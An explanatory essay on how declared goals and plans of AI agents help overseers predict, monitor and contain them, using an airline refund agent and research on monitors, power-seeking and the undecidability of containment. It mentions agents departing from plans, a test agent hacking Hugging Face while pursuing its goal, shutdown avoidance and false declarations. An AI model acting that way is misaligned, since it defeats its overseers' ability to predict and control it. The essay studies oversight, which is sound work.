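# Using the declared goals and plans of AI systems to predict and contain their behaviour

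## Declared goals, planned trajectories and what an overseer could do with them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps. It is usually a language model that can call software tools, for example to query a database or edit a file, and it continues after looking at each result. The people who run an agent often know in advance what it is for or what it is about to do, because a user has set it a task, its developer has published rules for it, or, with some agents, it has listed its steps before starting. How much do these statements help the people and programs overseeing the agent to predict its behaviour, notice when something goes wrong and limit the damage?

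Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation and refund the fare. Before using the booking system, the agent declares its steps: look up the reservation, work out how many hours ago the customer booked, cancel if the answer is 24 or less and otherwise refuse, then refund the amount on the reservation. The airline also has a rule that the agent may cancel only trips that nobody has started to fly, but the declared steps don't check for that. A customer who has already flown the outward leg could therefore get the whole fare back. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a cancellation plan with the same omission, which its software finds by formal proof before the agent makes any tool calls.

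The mock airline comes from a family of test environments for customer-service agents. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read it and six that change it. The written rules, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, include a warning that the booking software does not check eligibility, so the agent has to, and nothing later in the process catches a step it forgets.

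### Goals, plans and trajectories

A declared goal is an objective that the user, the developer or the system itself states for the system. Here the goal is to cancel the reservation and refund the customer. A declared plan, or planned trajectory, is the list of steps the agent says it will take. The trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs. If the lookup shows that the customer booked 26 hours ago, the agent refuses to cancel, so the trajectory contains no cancellation even though that was the goal and the agent followed its plan exactly.

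Barres and colleagues write the environment as a function, T: S × A → S × O, where S is the set of possible states (the database, plus the record of everything so far), A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Each action produces a new state and an observation, so a trajectory, leaving aside what the customer does, runs a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …. The agent chooses the actions, and a plan can commit it to some of them in advance, usually with conditions attached. The observations come from the database and the customer, so the agent cannot determine them by declaring a plan.

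Prediction means saying beforehand what the agent will do. Monitoring means examining its reasoning, internal activity or actions and raising an alert when something looks wrong. Containment means limiting what the agent can affect, whatever it intends. An airline could have any of these without the others. It could contain the agent fairly well without predicting its actions by giving it a login that opens only this customer's reservation. It could also predict the improper cancellation perfectly but fail to prevent it because nobody was in a position to stop the call.

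### How a language-model agent works

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, briefly describes the loop that turns a language model into an agent. The model reads the conversation so far and generates more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If that text is a message to a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

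The model affects the world only through tool calls and messages, and a program between the model and its tools can see every call and refuse any of them. A declared plan is only text in the same conversation. The model rereads it at each later step, which may well make the next action more likely to follow the plan, but nothing in the basic loop enforces it.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI keeps this text from users and developers for some of its models, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may contain unaligned content and partly for competitive reasons. An airline that builds on such a model may therefore have to judge its agent by the plan and the tool calls alone. Reading a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token, requires access to the model's internals,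 which the customer of a closed model does not have.

### Where a declared goal comes from

The user's task is the obvious source of a declared goal, but it usually leaves out most of what matters. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a clean desktop and loses all the files on it. To prevent this, OpenAI proposes that user and model agree on a scope before the work starts, covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In its example of a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. OpenAI kept this example in its October 2026 revision, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wanted such scopes in a semi-structured record with fields for allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, which a program could enforce.

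Developers declare goals too. The airline writes its policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any customer's message. The company that trained the model may also publish a behaviour document that applies much more widely. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, in a section headed "No other objectives", allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its applicable instructions, which excludes self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating resources. If models always followed this rule, it would be more useful to the airline than any list of steps, because it would rule out every goal that the customer, the airline and OpenAI had not supplied.

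OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models behave, and gives four reasons why models miss it. Training can lag behind edits to the text, can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a situation that training did not include. An overseer can look up when OpenAI edited the document, but there is no way to look up which unfamiliar situation will lead a model to depart from it.

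OpenAI also revises its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and repeated that current models do not yet fully reflect it, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomed a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown and to make their actions legible, but regretted that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Under the 2025 text, a model follows the version OpenAI trained it on and ignores later ones, so an overseer has to know which version applies to a given model. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and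 behaviour. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to them.

An overseer can also get a goal from the agent itself, by asking it or by recording what it writes. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents as they run, logs when an agent sets a goal or starts a plan, alongside its tool calls. Some agent toolkits expose these events in detail, while others expose little beyond the actions. The agent generates its report the same way it generates all its other text, so whether the report matches what drives its behaviour is an empirical question.

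Finally, an observer can infer an undeclared goal from the agent's actions. If the agent fetches a reservation and computes the hours since booking, the observer will guess that a cancellation is coming. If it then fetches the reservations of twenty strangers, the observer will revise that guess. Inference can also be wrong, but it does not depend on what the agent says about itself, so it can serve as a check on the declarations.

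### What an overseer could do with the declaration

A supervisor at the airline can use the agent's list to predict that it will do one lookup and one calculation, then either refuse the request or cancel the reservation and issue a refund. She can also compare the list with the rules and notice, while the reservation still exists, that the agent doesn't plan to check whether any of the trip has been flown. The policy that Barres and colleagues use already includes a small review of this kind, since the agent must list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes from the customer. But the customer is the wrong reviewer for this rule, because someone who has flown half the trip and wants the whole fare back has an incentive to say yes.

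The supervisor can turn the list into permissions that restrict the agent to this reservation, these tools and this refund. She can also keep the list and compare it with the trajectory as it unfolds. An agent that declared a cancellation and a refund and is now booking a new flight has departed from its declaration, even if airline policy permits every call it has made. One component of MI9 compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for its intended goal, to separate worrying drift from ordinary adaptation. A departure can trigger any of four levels of containment instead of a plain shutdown. Wang and colleagues report high detection with few false alarms over 1,000 scenarios, but the scenarios were synthetic and language models wrote the agents' traces. The paper is therefore better evidence of what overseers would like to do with declared goals than of how well it works on a live system.

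In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. The supervisor's permission list is capability control, while the Model Spec and Claude's constitution are attempts at motivation selection. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement, since a sufficiently capable system may find the flaws in whatever confines it. Using a declared goal connects the two approaches, because the overseer decides how tightly to limit the system based on a statement of what it is trying to do. If the statement is wrong, she may loosen limits that she needed.

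### Four conditions

An overseer can rely on a declaration in this way only if it is true, complete enough, informative about consequences, and checkable or enforceable. The airline agent can fail each of these conditions independently.

Suppose the agent declares the flown check and then skips it. The declaration was false, but the agent may not have been deceitful. Language models generate text with some randomness, and He and colleagues expect an agent to stray from its plan occasionally for that reason alone. The customer may also say something midway that changes the direction of the conversation. A forecast based on the declaration is equally wrong whatever the cause, but an overseer deciding whether to trust the agent again will want to know which it was.

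The original list can be true but incomplete, because it omits the check for whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. A reviewer who knows the rule can spot that gap. An action that the agent will take but hasn't mentioned is much harder to spot, because the list looks finished without it. For example, the agent might send the customer a compensation certificate, which the airline reserves for certain complaints about cancelled or delayed flights. How complete the list needs to be depends on the stakes. The overseer doesn't need to know how the agent will word its goodbye. But if the list has no step for a customer who has flown one leg, the overseer can't predict what the agent will do in a case where the rules call for a transfer to a human.

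An agent can truthfully declare every step of its plan, including the check for flights already flown, and still cause harm. Under the airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a reservation can hold up to five passengers. If a customer only meant to drop out of a family trip and the agent cancels the whole reservation, four other people could lose their seats. To foresee this, the overseer needs a world model, a representation of how actions change the environment. A goal alone is even less informative than a plan, because many routes can lead to it. OpenAI knew what it had assigned an agent to do in a test, but that did not prevent the agent from hacking the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that CNA links to models breaking rules in pursuit of assigned goals.

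The last condition is that the commitment is specific enough for a program to test, and that the program is placed where it can block the action. A program can't test a promise to follow airline policy carefully, even if the promise is sincere. It can test a requirement that a flown-status check on the same reservation must come back clear before any cancellation. If the airline has put the program between the agent and the booking system, the program can look for that check in the record of calls and refuse the cancellation if it is absent. A supervisor who reads the transcripts the next morning can check the same requirement, but it is too late to enforce it.

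If an agent can take only the steps it has declared, it gains little by declaring false ones, so the truth of its declaration matters less. It can still declare a harmful plan and follow it faithfully, so somebody has to judge the plan. Enforcement also covers only what the enforcing program can check. He et al. formalise the rules that they can check against the sequence of tool calls, which leaves out much of what an agent does. Clubic retells a case from the new Model Spec in which a user wants a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model must not invent a death in the family, but its declared plan (write to customer service, ask for the waiver) could be the same whether or not it did, because the lie would be in the wording of the message.

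## What knowing an agent's goal allows an observer to predict

Suppose the airline's agent has truthfully declared its goal of cancelling eligible reservations and refunding the fares, and it has no other goal. The supervisor still can't predict what it will do next without some idea of what it believes and how well it reasons. An agent that has misread the booking date will pursue the same goal with a different action.

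### Predicting from goals and beliefs

People predict one another by guessing what others want and believe, and how sensibly they will act on it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

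Dennett described two other ways to predict a system's behaviour. Under the physical stance, the observer uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. For a language model, that would mean following billions of arithmetic operations for every token. Under the design stance, the observer ignores the makeup and assumes that the system works as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. This is much easier, but it predicts only designed behaviour. It can't predict, in Dennett's example, what an alarm clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium. A similar problem arises when an AI system has learned something its developer never intended.

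Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. Once the airline agent has looked up a reservation, the supervisor can assume that it knows the fare and the booking time. She shouldn't assume that it knows whether the customer has flown unless it has checked. These assumptions are enough to predict the improper refund, even though the agent's goal is exactly what the airline wanted.

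An observer doesn't have to decide whether a language model really has beliefs. Dennett's later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that an observer can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". But she has to learn something from the attribution that she didn't already know. If she says that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, she can correctly predict that it won't move, but she already knew that. "The agent wants to be helpful" is just as uninformative if she interprets everything the agent does, after the fact, as an attempt to help.

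Dennett also noticed that language lets people express wishes nobody could have guessed from their behaviour, such as a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy, but pushes them to specify more than they meant. A diner who asks for baked beans, for example, has to say how many. Once someone has named a number, Dennett argued, keeping their word gives them an interest in getting exactly that number. An agent that has to list its steps in a form is in a similar position. Some of the detail in its plan may be there only because the form required it, and the agent may or may not treat that detail as a commitment.

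### Why outcomes can be easier to predict than actions

Dennett conceded that the intentional stance is poor at predicting details, such as a stock trader's exact trades or a politician's exact words, although it may support a confident prediction that the trader won't buy utilities today. He saw this lack of detail as a strength. In one of his examples, a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats aloud that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, then asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle, without knowing the route or the traffic. A Martian who predicted the same event from physics alone would have to calculate every collision that the driver avoided on the way.

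The listener can skip all this because the driver adjusts to whatever happens. If one shop has closed, he can go to another. Many trajectories therefore lead to the same outcome, and a forecaster who knows the goal can predict the outcome without knowing which trajectory the driver will take.

Chess puts numbers on the difference. The Elo system rates players from their results, and for a player rated D points above the opponent it gives an expected score of

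E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, this could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The forecaster needs only the two ratings and the knowledge that both players are trying to win. If the stronger player were secretly trying to lose, the same skill would produce close to the opposite result, so the forecast depends heavily on having the right goal.

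Knowing that a chess player wants to win rules out most moves at each turn, but it doesn't tell an observer which of the remaining moves the player will choose. Dennett estimated that a typical position has many legal moves but "perhaps half a dozen" worth considering. With six such moves at each turn, ten turns allow about 60 million sequences.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this combination of confidence about outcomes and ignorance about actions. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a better player than themselves, its programmers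 had to give up predicting its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has probably found something good that the observer missed.

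When a monitor flags an unexpected action by a competent agent, the action may be a mistake, or it may be an effective way to reach the goal that nobody foresaw. The flag alone doesn't show which, and an effective action may still be unacceptable.

Chess is also easier to predict than most work, because both players care only about the result and the rules limit how they can get it. An observer who knows that a competent airline agent wants to complete a refund can confidently predict that the customer will get the money, but cannot predict from that goal anything it leaves out, such as whose records the agent will open along the way. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similarly unforeseen way of pursuing an assigned task. An overseer who wants to contain an agent often cares more about how it pursues a goal than about the result.

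### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can predict a smarter system

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its terminal goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

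At most, this shows that an unaided person can't predict some decisions, which is much weaker than saying she can't predict any. Chess has forced moves, where one option is clearly better than the rest. A beginner who captures a grandmaster's queen can often predict that the grandmaster will recapture, and still lose the game. Ruling actions out requires even less ability. Even with no idea which move comes next, the beginner can be confident that the grandmaster won't resign in a winning position.

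The inference from predicting a system's decisions to being as smart as the system also fails if the predictor gets her information from the system. Someone who reads Deep Blue's moves off a screen can reproduce all of them without being a great chess player. A supervisor who reads a truthful declared plan is in the same position. Yampolskiy's proof gives the observer the system's goal but not its plan, so it provides no reason to think that truthful plans are uninformative. It does suggest that the supervisor may be unable to derive the plan herself, in which case she may also struggle to judge it.

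Arbital describes one exception to Vingean uncertainty: domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where superhuman play is impossible. The mock airline is more complicated, but its agent has only twelve tools, so its actions are easier to enumerate than those of an agent with a web browser and a command line. An overseer can therefore make an agent somewhat more predictable by narrowing what it can do, without learning more about its goal.

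Yampolskiy accepts that observers can still make statistical predictions that are better than random. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This makes unpredictability a matter of degree, which is more plausible than the proof and more useful to an overseer. However, the rule of thumb is not a measured law, and the closed domains are a clear exception to it.

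He also quotes several people who think some prediction is possible. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing agents to behave in ways that economic reasoning could predict. Bostrom added that if people knew which values the makers of a superintelligence would have, they could predict roughly what kind of world it would create. This is again a prediction of an outcome from a goal, and it holds only if the makers succeed in giving the system their values.

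The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that predictions about a world with dominant AI might become much less reliable but still be useful, and that people could at least rule out some possibilities, for instance with the laws of physics. This is the most useful reply for containment, because the airline also rules out possibilities when it restricts the agent's login.

Yampolskiy's remaining example comes from cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules. Some are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to work out their exact future than to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that coarser automata can reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems without the details. Similarly, an airline could forecast its agent's total refunds for the month fairly well without predicting any single conversation. But the coarse description has to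 include whatever the overseer is worried about, and a monthly refund total won't show that the agent sent one passenger's details to a stranger.

Safety requires that an AI not take certain actions, and an overseer can sometimes guarantee this without predicting which of the remaining actions it will take. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. Whether an overseer can rule out every harmful action in an open environment is a much harder question, but the difference in intelligence between her and the AI doesn't alone settle it.

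### Predictions that need little knowledge of the goal

An observer can make some predictions without knowing an agent's goal. In an example from Arbital, people discover an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for, because so many purposes require energy. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this reasoning to agents in general. Because self-preservation, resources, better technology and self-improvement would help with a wide range of final goals, capable agents with very different goals may pursue them all.

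An observer can sometimes predict that an agent will probably avoid shutdown without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single ending, in which somebody shuts the agent down. The second lets the agent choose between two other endings. If the agent's goal is simply a ranking of the three endings, and the observer considers every ranking equally likely, then the agent's favourite has a two-in-three chance of being behind the second door. The observer should therefore expect the agent to avoid shutdown with that probability.

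In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it optimal to keep more options open. The larger set of options must contain something like a copy of the smaller one. The theorems also assume that the environment is finite and that the agent observes it fully and acts optimally.

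Critics object to extending the argument from these conditions to real AI systems. Training doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible reward functions, so what holds for most reward functions need not hold for most of the systems that developers build. Trained systems don't act optimally either, and Turner has since criticised using results about optimal policies to forecast what trained systems will do. Even a very capable system might have goals that are too small to benefit from power, or goals that consist of rules about its own conduct. The thesis may also seem more obvious than it is because people are used to ambitious humans, whose desire for power may come directly from evolution rather than from reasoning. Yampolskiy's claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals goes well beyond what the theorems support.

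An observer who knows an agent's goal doesn't need to work out what most possible goals would favour. In the two-door example, an agent that ranks shutdown first will choose it, even if most rankings favour a different ending. Likewise, the supervisor can ask whether extra permissions would help with this particular refund. They might help an agent that cares only about closing one request if the booking system keeps rejecting its calls, but long-term self-preservation almost certainly wouldn't. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful to the supervisor as a list of things to watch for in case the declared goal is wrong or incomplete.

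### A known goal with an unknown world model

Two agents can share a goal and still act differently because they expect different consequences. Suppose both airline agents want to follow the policy, but one expects the booking software to reject improper cancellations and the other expects it to accept anything. They may behave identically in testing if no test customer has flown any of their trip. When a customer who has flown one leg asks for a refund, the first agent submits the cancellation and relies on the software to reject it if it is improper, while the second checks the policy first. A supervisor who knows only their shared goal can't tell which agent she has.

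In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind work out exactly how much an observer can predict when she knows an AI's goal. Their assumptions are generous to the observer. She sees what the AI does, what results, and how well each result scores on the AI's utility, Y. She also knows that the AI always picks the option with the highest expected utility. She doesn't know its world model, which the researchers represent as a structural causal model: a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables and from hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of those rules with a fixed value. The researchers claim only that such a model tracks the AI's choices, not that it describes how the AI works inside.

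An AI is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its beliefs about the consequences match the real probabilities. In symbols, P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables and P̂ for the AI's beliefs. Grounding makes the AI predictable in the environment where the observer watched it, but leaves open what she can predict after the environment changes.

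The AI is *weakly predictable* after a change if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision she rules out is the dangerous one.

Theorem 1 covers changes that fix a variable Z at a known value z. For a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the case, it reduces to a comparison of two numbers. The lowest value that decision d could have, in the AI's view, is the probability of seeing both Z = z and a good outcome under d in the original data. This assumes the worst about all the cases in which Z had a different value, since the data never show what fixing Z would do to them. The highest value that a rival decision d* could have is the corresponding probability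 under d*, plus the probability that Z ≠ z, because the observer now assumes the best about those cases. She can rule out d* if and only if, for some d,

lowest value of d > highest value of d*.

If this fails for every pair of decisions, the observer can construct world models that fit everything she has seen but lead the AI to different choices.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Z records a patient's blood pressure, and Y = 1 is the good outcome. In the original data, 40% of patients have Z = 1. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The two treatments work equally well for the other 60%. The AI therefore prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for all of them.

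Treatment 1 is sure to help the 40% who had Z = 1 anyway, so its value lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 helps half of that group, or 20% of all patients, so its value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's minimum advantage were above zero. Neither minimum is, so the AI could choose either treatment.

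Bellot and colleagues also give two world models that fit the data perfectly and disagree. Working out their equations gives these expected success rates:

| | Original patients, both models | Everyone at Z = 1, model A | Everyone at Z = 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would continue to choose treatment 1, while an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. Both are trying to cure as many patients as possible, and both correctly predicted every consequence in the original hospital, so an observer could not have told them apart by watching them there.

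The observer can predict more if the new situation was already common in the data. If the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stayed the same but those patients made up more than two thirds of the original group, she could rule out treatment 0 and, since there are only two treatments, know exactly what the AI would do. Theorem 2 shows that observing an AI grounded in several environments also tightens the bounds. This is a good reason to test an agent under conditions close to those of its intended use, since even many tests elsewhere might not show what it would do there.

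Theorem 3 covers a vaguer change, in which the AI learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever data she has collected, and every minimum advantage falls to −1, the lowest possible value. For example, if an overseer tells an agent only that "the refund system works differently now", what she learned from watching it no longer lets her rule out any of its decisions. More information about the new environment can help. In the medical example, if both the AI and the observer know that 90% of the new patients will have Z = 1, one of the minimum advantages rises to at least −0.55, although this is still too low to exclude a treatment.

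The bounds weaken when the assumptions are relaxed. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI doesn't always notice small differences in utility, the observer can exclude an option only when another is better by some margin. If the AI optimises its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases that the measurement counts as healthy, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, both bounds are −1. A declared goal that is roughly right can therefore still help the observer predict what the AI will do, but only if she knows roughly how wrong it might be.

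Theorem 1 can't be applied directly to an airline agent, because real language-model agents don't come with a short list of variables and decisions. But if prediction fails for an AI that always maximises a known utility in a toy hospital with two treatments, an observer can't expect the goal alone to be enough in a messier setting. This applies to an observer who has only behavioural data. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the structure of the AI's causal model tightens the bounds, and a declared plan might supply some of that knowledge. An agent that writes "submit the cancellation, since the system will reject it if any leg has been flown" has disclosed the belief that the supervisor was missing, provided that it acts on that belief.

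### What behaviour can't show about goals

The supervisor might try to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour instead of relying on the declaration, or at least use the behaviour to check the declaration. Both require an assumption about how competent the agent is. For example, a chess player who loses every game could be a terrible player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose.

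*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. The paper focuses on humans, but its formal argument applies to any agent. It splits the agent into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. Together they produce a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer knows π completely and tries to recover p and R.

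Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Anything an agent does is therefore consistent with any goal it has declared, given some form of irrationality. Even if the declared goal is true, an overseer can't use it to predict the agent's behaviour without also assuming something about how well the agent pursues it.

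Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy π. In another, it is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what π specifies at every moment. A third explanation reverses both the planner and the reward of the correct one, so that the agent wants the opposite of what it really wants and is systematically bad at getting it. This produces identical behaviour, and the program is hardly any longer because it only needs two minus signs.

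They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short to write.

Since the observer in this argument already knows the agent's policy π, she can predict everything the agent will do in the situations that π covers. The ambiguity about the agent's goal matters when she wants to act on that goal, for example by giving it to a more capable agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if she optimises the wrong reward function, she could lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

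People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People don't get these beliefs from observation alone. Bellot and colleagues make such an assumption when they stipulate that the AI maximises expected utility. People can make these assumptions about each other fairly safely because they have dealt with other people all their lives. It is less clear which assumptions suit a language model that can write working software but miscounts the hours since a booking.

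If the airline agent has declared that it follows the refund policy but wrongly refuses one in ten eligible customers, it may be miscalculating hours, or it may be trying to save the airline money. To tell which, the supervisor could check whether it also pays refunds that it should have refused, since an agent that only miscalculates should sometimes do so. But this test is reliable only if the agent's miscalculations wouldn't all happen to favour the airline.

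## What computability theory rules out, and what it leaves possible

An overseer who can't establish an agent's goal by watching it might try using a program to analyse the agent's code and determine whether it will ever do something harmful. Several computer scientists argue that this is mathematically impossible for advanced AI. Their argument rests on theorems about what any program can determine about other programs, so it would apply even to a superhuman overseer, whereas Yampolskiy's depended on the AI being smarter than its overseer.

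### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, running on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after an hour could stop a minute later or go on forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to a proof that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

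To see why, suppose somebody had written such an algorithm, H. She could use it to write another program, G, that takes the text of a program as its input. G runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If H returns "stops", G enters an endless loop, and if H returns "runs forever", G stops. When she gives G its own text, whatever H returns about G is wrong, so H can't exist.

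In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. Calculating refunds correctly is a semantic property, but having the word "refund" in the code is not, and a text search can check for it. The theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

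The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose the airline had a perfect checker for refund programs. To find out whether an unrelated program A stops on input i, someone could write a wrapper that runs A on i, discards the result and then calculates the refund correctly. The wrapper is a correct refund program if A stops, but if A runs forever, it never returns a refund. Checking the wrapper would therefore show whether A stops. Since no program can determine this for every A and i, the perfect checker can't exist.

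### The proof that harm is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They start from a best case in which people have already managed to express what counts as safe in a precise programming language. They then define two functions for a program R with input D, where D could be as complex as the state of the world:

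- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm(R, D) returns TRUE, and lets it run otherwise.

Control can't work without Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm is impossible. It uses a third program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

1. Run the program T on the input I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.

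The first step can't hurt anyone, because T is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that only reads and writes symbols on its own tape. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops on I, so it harms humans if and only if T stops. No Harm can always finish with the right answer, because Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would then solve the halting problem for any T and I.

The proof rules out a perfect checker of any kind, including one that only reads R's code. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a solution would have to simulate R in isolation, but the proof doesn't depend on that claim.

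The proof also has little to do with intelligence. A short program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and pay an improper refund if it finds one. Anyone who could determine whether the program will ever pay that refund could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can harm people and can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it receives as input. They conclude that containing such a machine is "incomputable". They are right that a single fixed agent can raise the halting problem through its inputs. If the airline gave its agent a command line, a customer could ask it to run some program T and issue a refund when T finishes, and no algorithm could correctly predict, for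 every such request, whether it would lead to a refund.

But an agent's ability to run any program doesn't make every question about it undecidable. The airline could route the agent's calls to the booking system through software that drops every refund call. Whatever program the agent ran, the airline would then know that the agent couldn't issue a refund through that system. The proof shows that no single algorithm gives the right verdict on every program, but not that any particular machine is impossible to contain.

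### Checkers that refuse when unsure

Control must block every harmful program and let every harmless one run. An overseer who cares mainly about blocking harm can relax the second requirement and use a checker that permits a program only after finding a proof that the program is harmless. Such a checker also refuses harmless programs for which it finds no proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, and compilers for many programming languages already do something similar when they reject any program whose data types they can't match up, even if it would have run without an error.

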